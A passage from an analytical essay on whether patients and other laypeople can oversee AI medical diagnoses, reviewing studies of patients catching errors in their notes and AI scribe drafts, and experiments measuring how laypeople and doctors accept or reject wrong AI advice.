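| Weighing rival diagnoses | Contested: interactional or contributory | It depends on knowing what else causes these signs, and how often |
| Deciding what risk to accept | Experience of one's own case | The patient has to live with the result |
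| Making sure that a confirming test takes place | None | It takes persistence, not medical knowledge |
| Comparing the outcome with the diagnosis | None if a test gives a clear answer, otherwise contributory | A laboratory report can name the disease, but recovery can have many causes |
| Stopping or escalating | None | A person can refuse to act on an answer, or send it to an expert, without having a better one |

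The tasks marked "none" in the table usually rely on expert work that somebody else has already done. A list of alarm signs, for example, draws on doctors' knowledge of which symptoms point to dangerous diseases, so the reader only has to recognise the symptoms. Most people can use a list with the entry "one leg is swollen", but few could if the entry were "unilateral oedema". Even a clear list leaves out some dangerous cases, so a patient with none of the listed signs can't conclude that the diagnosis is right.

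Patients will find it easier to check that the facts behind a diagnosis are true than that they are complete. They can correct a wrong date, but may not notice that a recent long flight is missing if they don't know it makes a blood clot more likely. One remedy is to collect the patient's whole history before anyone has a diagnosis in mind. *Ten years on*, a review of patient involvement in diagnosis, describes a form on which patients write their medical history and list of problems before a visit, so that the clinician can include them in the notes. Patients and clinicians responded well to it. An AI could use the same information.

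Deciding what risk to accept requires a technical estimate of that risk first. But whether a one-in-fifty chance of cancer justifies minor surgery depends on what the patient cares about, and a doctor has no special authority over that.

Dividing oversight in this way can leave people unsure who is responsible for what, so each task needs a person who knows that it is theirs. Crootof and colleagues criticise policymakers who notice something an algorithm does badly and add a human to do it, without considering how the two will work together. They give the example of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer the steering to one another without realising it. A display showed which station was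 steering, but the print was so small that neither helmsman noticed that the wrong station had control. In medicine, a biopsy might never be booked because the patient is waiting for the clinic to book it and the clinic is waiting for the patient to call.

### Errors that patients find in their own records

The best evidence that laypeople can do any of these tasks comes from patients who read their doctors' notes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three American health systems that let them read their visit notes online. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, not counting spelling errors, and 42% of those considered the mistake serious.

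Bell and colleagues could classify 356 of the mistakes that patients called very serious. The largest groups concerned diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%), and medications or allergies (14.0%). Another 6.5% were about notes that described a different patient. A pianist saw a doctor about hand pain, but the note recorded none. Another patient's note listed lung cancer, which the patient had never had.

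Patients can recognise such mistakes from experience of their own case, but some also found errors by comparing documents. One woman's doctor had diagnosed a failed pregnancy and advised her to end it, because the sac had reached 25 mm with no sign of an embryo. She compared the doctor's note with her ultrasound report, which gave the size as 2.5 mm. Another patient noticed that a summary mentioned two cancerous lymph nodes while the full report mentioned three, which changed the treatment. Neither patient needed to know how to diagnose the condition to see that two documents disagreed, and such a disagreement is a good reason to question any diagnosis that relies on one of them.

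The survey does not show how many mistakes patients miss. Bell and colleagues did not check the reports against the records. Only 21.7% of the people they invited responded, and these respondents were mostly white and well educated. Among note readers with a master's degree or doctorate, 25.6% reported a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those who had not studied beyond high school. People who worked in health care reported mistakes more often than others (30.9% against 19.4%), so medical knowledge may help even with this task. But *Patients' perceptions of their doctors' notes and after-visit summaries* reports that patients at safety-net clinics, which mainly serve people with little money or insurance, also noticed inaccuracies, mostly in their lists of problems and medications.

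An earlier pilot did check what patients reported. According to OpenNotes, the American movement to give patients access to their notes, the patients of 41 doctors could send comments through a reporting tool. Of those who sent comments, 23% raised a possible safety concern. Clinicians confirmed 64% of the reported items as definite or possible safety concerns, and 57% of the cases led to a change in the record or in care. That accuracy is good for people without medical training, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a clinician's time. But participation was low. Only 44% of patients read their notes, and one in twelve of those used the tool, so fewer than one patient in a hundred raised a safety concern.

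AI now writes many of these notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They had AI models search 565 notes for errors, then had two models from different families try to refute each important error. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one important error was not refuted. This share depends heavily on the standard used, and ranged from 28% to 97% in a sample of notes judged by other standards.

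The kinds of error matter more here than the exact rate. The errors were concentrated in allergies, medications and invented details of the patient's identity. Some notes of telephone calls presented what the patient had said as the findings of a physical examination. Patients are well placed to notice all of these, since they know what they are allergic to and whether anyone examined them. The same is true of an error that Bala (2026) reports from a trial at UC Davis Health in California, in which an AI scribe recorded diabetes in a woman who did not have it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), who ran the trial, found in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that more than 80% of the notes were free of significant errors but that a few could have caused serious harm. They want clinicians to review the notes carefully. According to TechTarget, UC Davis also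 lets patients suggest corrections.

In *What Patients Want from an Ambient Scribe*, Norris, Salmi and colleagues (2026) had a panel of 14 patients and two clinicians watch visits role-played by actors or volunteers, then read the AI-written notes. The panel found factual errors and omissions. In one case, the AI had recorded anxiety as a diagnosis when the patient was reacting to the situation. The study was designed to learn what patients want from such notes, so the share of errors they catch is still unknown.

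Relatives may also know a case well enough to find errors. In *Whom Should We Regard as a Legitimate Stakeholder*, O'Neill and DesRoches (2025) ask who has a legitimate interest in the accuracy of a patient's record. They discuss someone who was going through a spouse's hospital bills and was upset by how the online record described the spouse. A hospital that accepts corrections only from patients would miss errors that a husband or wife has noticed, and very ill patients may be unable to check their records themselves.

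### Judging a diagnosis without being able to make one

The contested tasks are judging whether the signs support a diagnosis and weighing rival diagnoses. Sceptics usually mean these tasks when they talk about evaluating a diagnosis. A doctor who regularly diagnoses the disease in question can do both. The disagreement is about people with interactional expertise, such as a hospital manager or a patient who has discussed one disease with specialists for twenty years. Someone who has only just heard of the disease has neither this expertise nor the doctor's, so the outcome of the disagreement does not affect them.

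Collins and Evans argue that people with interactional expertise already make technical judgments about work they cannot do. Managers use it to run technical projects, reviewers use it to assess grant applications, and some coaches use it to coach sports they have never played. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* give the example of an architect who can recommend tiles without having laid any. Hospitals rely on something similar when specialists meet to discuss a cancer patient. After years of talking with pathologists, a surgeon who cannot read a biopsy slide may still know enough to ask whether the pathologist's diagnosis explains what the scan shows.

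The reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* in Physics World disagrees about peer review. He would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. He thinks experience of doing physics, including its mathematics and data handling, matters more than knowing what specialists consider important. By the same reasoning, a skin specialist might judge a diagnosis of heart disease better than an interpreter who has spent years in a heart clinic.

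Collins's own experience gives the reviewer some support. He once tried to use what he had learned among gravitational-wave physicists to work out principles for analysing their data. This led to a heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

*On interactional expertise* argues that Collins applies the concept too broadly by putting activists, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. Their differences matter for oversight. An administrator who has approved and rejected technical plans for years has seen some of those decisions turn out badly, while a journalist may have talked to the same scientists without having to decide anything.

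Diagnosis also depends on perception. Someone has to see the pattern in a mole or hear the murmur in a heartbeat before anyone can judge whether the signs support a diagnosis. People learn to perceive these signs by examining many patients. An interactional expert can discuss a murmur with a cardiologist but has to rely on someone else to detect it. If the AI both reports the murmur and makes the diagnosis, the interactional expert can check only whether the diagnosis fits the reported murmur.

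Another advantage of a committee is that a physicist will probably be there to object if a manager misunderstands the physics. Someone overseeing an AI alone can only ask the AI, which may repeat its own mistake.

Interactional expertise therefore seems to be enough to find a gap in a diagnosis, provided that someone reliable has described the signs, but it is often not enough to decide whether the gap matters. In his dispute with Barish, Collins likewise found an assumption that needed defending but left the decision to Barish. This limitation is not so serious for an overseer, who can take the case to a doctor after finding a gap.

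Laypeople can ask some of the questions an expert would ask, even if they can't weigh the answers. *What Else Could It Be?* (Hill, Coppinger and colleagues, 2024) collects questions that various sources recommend patients ask during a diagnosis. It cites an estimate that more than 75% of diagnostic errors in outpatient care result from breakdowns in communication between patients and clinicians. Asking a doctor the question in the title can make the doctor reconsider the diagnosis and weigh the alternatives. An AI can also answer it with a list of other possible diagnoses. A layperson can't judge which is most likely, but might notice that one is dangerous and that nobody has tested for it.

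### A suspicious mole

In his interview with Michigan Law, Price imagines an AI that examines a photograph of a lesion on a patient's arm and calls it precancerous. He contrasts this with a system in which a dermatologist confirms the finding. Suppose there is no dermatologist, and the AI tells a man that his mole is a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless waxy growth.

He can start with facts the AI lacks. It was given only one photograph, but he knows that the mole has grown over the past three months and has bled once. He can then look up the warning signs of melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. The usual list includes an asymmetrical shape, an uneven border, several colours, a width of more than 6 mm, and change over time. He can see that his mole has changed without knowing why melanomas look like this.

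He can also read what the maker says about the tool. If the maker tested it on pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors press against the skin, its published accuracy may not apply to his phone photo. It also may not apply if the test pictures showed mostly pale skin and his is dark.

He is much less able to judge whether the mole looks like a keratosis. A dermatologist would examine it through a dermatoscope for structures he has never learned to recognize. Weighing the other possible diagnoses is just as difficult, because some keratoses look like melanomas and some melanomas look harmless. The manager of a skin clinic might know this from years of talking to dermatologists, and could ask how melanoma was ruled out, but would still need a dermatologist to examine the mole.

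The man can decide what risk to accept once a doctor has told him roughly how likely cancer is. He might gladly accept a small scar in exchange for certainty, while someone who has already had six harmless moles removed might prefer to wait and watch this one. If the doctor recommends removal, the man has to make sure it happens. OpenNotes says researchers suggest that reading notes can prevent delays by reminding patients of tests and referrals. A presentation published by IPFCC, an American institute for patient- and family-centred care, quotes a patient who had a skin lesion removed after learning from the notes that it was precancerous and that the doctor wanted to remove it.

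After the mole is removed, a laboratory report will usually show whether it was a melanoma, and the man can compare that result with the AI's diagnosis. If the report describes a borderline case, he will need a specialist to interpret it. If he has no biopsy, he learns almost nothing from feeling fine a month later, because an early melanoma rarely makes people feel ill.

Here, stopping means not relying on the AI's reassurance, and escalating means showing the mole to a doctor. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI has called 1,000 moles harmless and 20 of them are melanomas. Owners report recent growth in 14 of the 20 melanomas and 98 of the 980 harmless moles, so they are seven times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. Their reports alone would not justify treating all 112 moles as cancer, but if they show those moles to a dermatologist who is right 90% of the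 time, the dermatologist will recognise about 13 of the 14 melanomas and wrongly suspect about 10 of the 98 harmless moles, most of which a biopsy will clear.

The owners achieve this only because the AI had no information about the growth. With that information, the AI would probably have flagged some of the 14 melanomas itself, and the owners' reports would add less. Reporting an uneven border adds little because the AI's photograph already shows it. Alarm signs are therefore most useful to an overseer when they concern information the AI lacks.

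### Whether software could do the layperson's tasks

A critic can object that this view keeps a role for lay overseers by making it trivial. If a task requires only following a list, software could do it. Collins and Evans use the term "mimeomorphic" for actions that people can coordinate by following set rules, without understanding each other's work. An overseer who does nothing else is replaceable and provides little protection.

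Software already does some of this work. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* describes AI Monshin, a program that patients use on a tablet in the waiting room. It asks about 20 questions, choosing each one based on the previous answers, then gives the doctor a summary and ten possible diagnoses. Software could also check whether a patient belongs to a group that the AI's maker tested it on, send reminders about a biopsy, and compare thousands of diagnoses with their outcomes, and it would miss these tasks less often than a person.

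Defenders of the task-by-task view can accept most of this. If software runs a checklist more reliably, patients are safer when it does, and keeping a human in the job for that person's sake would be one of the roles unrelated to safety. But AI Monshin still gets its answers from the patient. Without earlier photographs, software needs someone who has seen a mole before to report whether it has grown.

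A list also covers only what its writer anticipated. A woman may notice that her father is confused in a way she has never seen before, even though the list doesn't mention it. Collins and Evans think people rarely manage to coordinate their work by rules alone, which is a reason to leave room for such observations. This advantage may shrink as AI improves, because better software would ask better questions and need fewer of them.

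Software cannot take over the decision about what risk to accept in the same way. It might accurately predict what the man with the mole would choose, but he would still be entitled to choose differently. He can also stop relying on the AI if it malfunctions. A checklist built into the same AI might fail along with it, although a separate program could avoid this problem.

The objection is strongest when the person can supply information but has no power to make anyone act on it. In Bell and colleagues' survey, one patient's note recorded that her blood pressure was 86/56 and that she denied feeling lightheaded or dizzy. She said she had told the nurse she felt faint, lightheaded and weak. She called the cardiology department to report the mistake, but nobody replied, and the note stayed as it was.

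## Whether laypeople can tell a wrong AI diagnosis from a right one

The patient whose note said she wasn't dizzy knew the note was wrong because she remembered being dizzy. Memory is less help in judging whether symptoms fit a diagnosis, and sceptics expect a layperson's objections to a diagnosis to be no better than chance. Several researchers have tested this by giving laypeople AI diagnoses or medical answers, some of them wrong, and recording which ones they accepted.

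### An AI that misjudged two images in twelve

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without a medical background to decide whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. After a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma and some practice, participants judged 12 images with and without an AI's advice. The researchers selected the images so that the AI was always right on ten and wrong on two, an accuracy of 83.3%, which is close to its actual performance.

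The AI's advice raised people's accuracy from 69.7% when they judged alone to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by accepting every answer. Lay oversight therefore lowered accuracy by 7.5 points compared with the AI alone.

Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary moles, on which accuracy rose by 11 points, while on melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. With the AI's advice, people mainly suspected fewer harmless moles, and they missed about as many melanomas as before. Since a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor, the advice improved safety less than the overall figure suggests.

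### What explanations changed

Participants saw the AI's advice in one of four forms. Some got only its answer and confidence level. Others also got a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, similar images with the same label, or a short written explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's unaided judgments.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
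|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The difference between the two situations was significantly larger with written explanations than with the bare answer, but the overall gain was not. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, rounds the two figures for written explanations to about 13% and about 21%.

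If the effects stayed the same size with other AIs, laypeople given written explanations would diagnose more accurately than they would unaided whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. Many AIs are now right much more often than that, so a layperson who has no other help will usually be more accurate with an AI that gives explanations. Whether the layperson is also more accurate than the AI alone depends on which of its answers they reject.

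If we assume that, before seeing any advice, people were equally accurate on the images the AI got right and those it got wrong, we can roughly estimate how often they rejected its answers. People who saw only the answer and its confidence rejected about 55% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones, so they were 2.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. People who read a written explanation rejected 49% and 17%, which made them 2.9 times as likely. On this estimate, the explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers but hardly affected their ability to tell them apart.

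These ratios are better than chance, so the sceptics' prediction is wrong for this task. But people would need a ratio above 5 for their overruling to improve on an AI that is right 83.3% of the time. The estimate is also too high if the images that misled the AI were hard for people too. Even without the assumption about starting accuracy, an overall accuracy of 75.8% means that the average ratio was at most about 3.4.

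The participants could also see the mole and had just learned what to look for, so they had some grounds for doubt that did not come from the AI. A patient who reads that a pain is muscular can't look at the muscle to check. Xu and colleagues found that people did better than the AI on some images with atypical or unexpected features, while the AI did better where the signs of disease were subtle.

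### Why a good explanation can support a wrong answer

Three dermatologists rated each explanation for how accurately it described the image and how much it would help with the diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 9 to 12 points more from written text than from similar images or heat maps. Text had no such advantage when the explanations were good. This suggests that people had trouble judging the explanations, since poor ones should have persuaded them less.

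In the MIT news report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe goes further and says that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint supports a weaker claim. Poor text persuaded people more than poor pictures did, but there was no significant evidence that it persuaded them more than good text did.

Good explanations caused a different problem. When the AI was wrong, written explanations that the dermatologists had rated highly lowered people's performance by 12 points more than equally well-rated heat maps. The way the researchers produced the text helps explain how a wrong diagnosis could have a good explanation. One model classified the image. The researchers then gave its answer to a second model, GPT-4V, with no option to reject it and an instruction to justify it briefly to a layperson, mentioning only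 signs that it was certain of.

In one case, the first model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma. The explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. A layperson could confirm this from the photograph and feel that they had checked the diagnosis, without knowing that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues say that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident, so a model allowed to express doubt might have misled fewer people.

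People could not rely much on their own confidence to catch the AI's mistakes. The AI's advice raised confidence by less than two points on average, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Someone who planned to see a doctor only when unsure would then have stayed home in some of the cases where a visit mattered most.

### Whether judging first helps

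A common proposal is to have people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. Half of Xu and colleagues' participants did this, while the other half saw the AI's advice with each image and then reconsidered without it.

Whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment made no significant difference to their final accuracy. The researchers call people deferential if they ended up wrong on every image the AI got wrong. The share of deferential people averaged 8.4 percentage points higher among those who saw the advice first, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but these results don't support a claim that strong. In the heartbeat experiment, too, judging first did not protect people when the AI began to fail.

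Deferential participants were less accurate than the others even before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the definition of deferential exaggerates the difference because it includes people who would have misjudged both images without any advice. With only two wrong answers per person, it is hard to separate deference from a lack of skill.

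### Whether the doctors resisted the AI's errors

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary-care doctors the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, and let them list up to three possibilities. Each doctor saw 12 images, and the AI was right on about 79% of them. When the AI was wrong, its advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it. Zewe describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

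But the doctors' accuracy could not fall far, because without the AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Together, the 153 doctors saw roughly 380 wrong AI answers. If they were as accurate on those images as on the rest, they started with the right diagnosis in only about 44 cases, or about 11 for each form of advice. In the others, a doctor could have replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis without changing the score. The doctors could therefore have deferred to the AI often even though their score did not change. The laypeople's accuracy could fall much further because they were choosing between two answers and started at about 70%.

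The doctors did not follow the AI blindly, since they often did not rank its correct diagnosis first. Its advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points, to about 33%, so they ranked its correct diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases where it gave one. They were more willing to list it as a possibility, and the right disease appeared among their three choices about 60% of the time, up from 16%. This looks like general caution towards the AI, which would make them less likely to accept both its right and wrong answers.

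A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because they had the same task as the doctors. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong, and the share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher after the researchers adjusted for other differences. People who knew more about skin disease were also less likely to be deferential. The definition of deference complicates this result too, because people with more knowledge are more likely to correctly diagnose an image that the AI got wrong. Still, the results suggest that expertise offers some protection against wrong AI diagnoses, and trials with other clinicians test this more directly.

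Doctors responded differently to written explanations, which improved their accuracy less than the bare answer did (17.7 points against 25.8), though the gap could be chance. But the explanations brought the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. However, seeing the explanations before making a judgment raised the share of deferential doctors by 19 points, the largest increase for any form of advice. Columbia DBMI calls this a weak point in the doctors' resistance.

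### Facts that never reach the chatbot

In the skin experiments, the AI already had the photograph. A patient using a chatbot usually has to describe the problem, which adds another source of error. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and asked them to imagine they were the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

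When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds. Across all participants, about 43% of choices of care were right, with no significant difference between the groups, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

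The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. On average, that is about 26 percentage points below the original 95%. Accuracy fell at least another 34 points between the chatbot's suggestions and the user's final answer.

Incomplete information explains part of the earlier loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important facts. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. These facts all pointed towards gallstones and were in the text the participant had just read, which a real patient wouldn't have.

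A single missing fact can matter a lot. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages. But only the participant told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed. The model should have asked the other participant about this, as a doctor would.

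Doctors put a lot of effort into collecting these facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which, for 66 of them, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the diagnosis that was eventually accepted. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for medical questions. When the description of a borderline case included family or friends playing down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's advice on how soon to get care changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. So a relative who says "it's probably nothing" can influence the AI's answer, and the patient may then take that answer as independent support for the relative's opinion.

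The 94.9% figure is for an AI working alone from a complete description by doctors, which a patient at home doesn't have. An AI that receives only half the facts will do worse, however good its medical knowledge is. The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% therefore reflects incomplete descriptions as well as poor oversight.

### Choosing among a chatbot's suggestions

The later loss is more relevant to oversight, because the user has the chatbot's suggestions and must decide which to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have yielded about 34% correct, so participants' choices improved on chance by less than five percentage points.

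These figures give approximate rates of objection. If everything that people listed came from the chatbot, they dropped about 44% of its wrong suggestions and 31% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.4. That ratio is lower than in the mole experiment, where people had a photograph and a lesson. These estimates are only a rough guide, because some people added conditions of their own and because a doctor's list of possible diagnoses also contains conditions that turn out to be wrong.

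Laypeople struggle to pick the right diagnosis even when dermatologists supply the suggestions. Lutton (2026), writing for Managed Healthcare Executive, describes a trial in *JAMA Dermatology* in which laypeople tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. Those who searched the web were right 7.9% of the time, and those who saw an AI's suggestions were right 22.8% of the time. A third group used the same kind of interface with suggestions from panels of dermatologists, and was right only 36.2% of the time. The AI made people more confident and more accurate, but it did not improve their understanding of what to do next.

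Some participants in the chatbot study relied on how confident or fluent the model sounded. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left little room for the model to suggest anything else. But one person deliberately withheld a fact about the case and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. This is a clever test that doesn't depend on the model's fluency, since a correct diagnosis should fit a symptom the model wasn't given. The risk is that the model may need the withheld fact to make the right diagnosis.

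Users also corrected the model in some conversations. In one about renal colic, the pain that a kidney stone can cause, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Bean and colleagues take this as evidence that non-experts can manage some of a model's errors, but do not say how often this happens. The example also supports the view that laypeople can check the facts behind a diagnosis.

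A layperson could have spotted other mistakes too. One model told a user in Britain to call Australia's emergency number. Another discussed the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the scenario, instead of the symptoms.

### Accepting inaccurate medical answers

Laypeople may also fail because they rarely object to an AI's answers. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors online and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and 56% counted as highly accurate. The rest counted as inaccurate, including some that the physicians doubted but did not reject outright.

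In one of the experiments, 96 laypeople judged a selection of these answers without knowing who had written them. They considered 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were 2.6 times as likely to object to an inaccurate AI answer as to an accurate one, about the same ratio as in the mole experiment. But they objected so seldom that, out of 1,000 AI answers with the same mix of quality, they would have objected to only 57 of the 440 inaccurate ones.

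Participants said they were about as likely to follow inaccurate AI advice as accurate AI advice or a doctor's advice. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether an answer came from a doctor or an AI. They were right about half the time, and were just as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. Accurate and inaccurate answers did not differ significantly in length, tone or reading difficulty, so these features could not have helped anyone tell them apart.

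When participants were told that a doctor had written an AI answer, they trusted it more if it was accurate but not if it was inaccurate. Shekar and colleagues think the doctor's name raises trust only when the answer is also good. If so, laypeople respond to something in an answer's content, even though they seldom reject bad answers.

An AI's opinion can also change people's minds whether or not it is right. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of patients and chose among three possible diagnoses. A recorded voice, which participants heard as an AI's, then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one. The researchers had written a plausible explanation for every option and decided whether the voice would agree without considering which diagnosis was right. People changed their answer 45.7% of the time when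 the voice disagreed and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. A human-like voice had no more influence than a machine-like one.

The participants came largely from the researchers' own networks. They kept more than half of their answers after a disagreement, so they were not deferring blindly. The 1.2% figure is more worrying for safety, because agreement also made people more confident. A patient who wrongly believes that a chest pain is muscular, and hears the same from a chatbot, will probably stop looking for other causes.

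### Imaginary patients, older models and nobody to ask

The people in these experiments were not ill and worked from a photograph or description of someone else, so they could not add facts that the researchers had left out. Real patients may do better because they know more about their own case, or worse because pain and fear make it harder to describe symptoms clearly. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions that people might recognise, and think that results could differ for rare ones.

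The experiments with live language models used versions from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much more accurate. Improvement could affect the two failures differently. A chatbot that asks whether a headache came on suddenly will recover some of the facts users leave out. It will also make fewer wrong suggestions, which helps people who accept whatever it says. But users who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones don't get better at it when the wrong ones become rarer, and they then need to be better at it to overrule the AI correctly. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would do better.

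Testing newer models without people won't settle this. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did poorly on different scenarios. A developer who relied on them would have overestimated how well the chatbot worked and misjudged where it failed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports a demonstration with models chosen to resemble current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but the demonstration tested the models' responses, not what members of the public did with them.

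The experiments also gave people no way to get help with a doubtful answer. Participants in the chatbot study could say they would see a doctor, but no doctor examined them. Participants in the mole experiment had to choose between melanoma and nevus, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that laypeople more often have to decide whether a mole needs medical attention.

That difference could reverse the result. Suppose each participant had sent every image on which they disagreed with the AI to a dermatologist who is right 90% of the time, regardless of whether the AI is right. On the earlier assumption about starting accuracy, people who judged the images before seeing any advice would have sent 37% of them, for a final accuracy of about 91%. People who first read the AI's written explanation would have sent only 22%, for about 89%. Both figures are higher than the AI's 83.3%, although the same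 people did worse than the AI when they had to decide the answer themselves.

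## Whether medical training protects against wrong AI diagnoses

That calculation assumed that a dermatologist would be right 90% of the time, even on moles the AI had misjudged, so sending doubtful moles to one worked. Sceptics of lay oversight who ask for an expert overseer make a similar assumption. But experts usually see the AI's answer too, and several trials have measured how a wrong answer affects their diagnoses.

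### Doctors who saw planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were offered the recommendations as the model had written them, and the other half were offered versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six patients. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

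Three physicians graded the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some wrong ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three patients whose recommendations had no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors who saw planted errors were right about 54% to 62% of the other three patients, a loss of 29 to 37 points.

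Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but it may have a second cause. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial compared good advice with bad advice. Even a doctor who completely ignored a wrong recommendation would miss the help that a correct one gives. All the doctors had also taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that it did not solve the problem.

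The doctors still did much better than the AI they were overseeing, reaching 76.1% accuracy in the group with planted errors, where accepting every recommendation would have given at most 50%. However, few AIs in use are wrong half the time. If the doctors responded the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would lower its accuracy to about 89%, because they would go wrong on nearly a tenth of the cases it got right. They might overrule an AI with such a good record less often, but then they would catch fewer of its mistakes.

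Working conditions could make doctors more likely to accept AI recommendations uncritically. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue on long shifts and a preference for speed over thoroughness among the possible causes. The doctors in the trial had more than 12 minutes per patient.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should answer first

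If seeing a wrong answer misleads doctors, reaching their own diagnosis first might help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared AI-first and doctor-first diagnosis with 70 American doctors and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they wrote down their diagnoses, gave them to the AI along with the case, and then revised their answers. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

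| Who answered | Average score for diagnostic reasoning |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before the AI, after revising | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of a few points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. Neither group did better than the AI alone. Among those who answered first, the AI's opinion improved this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12 (about 8% of the total).

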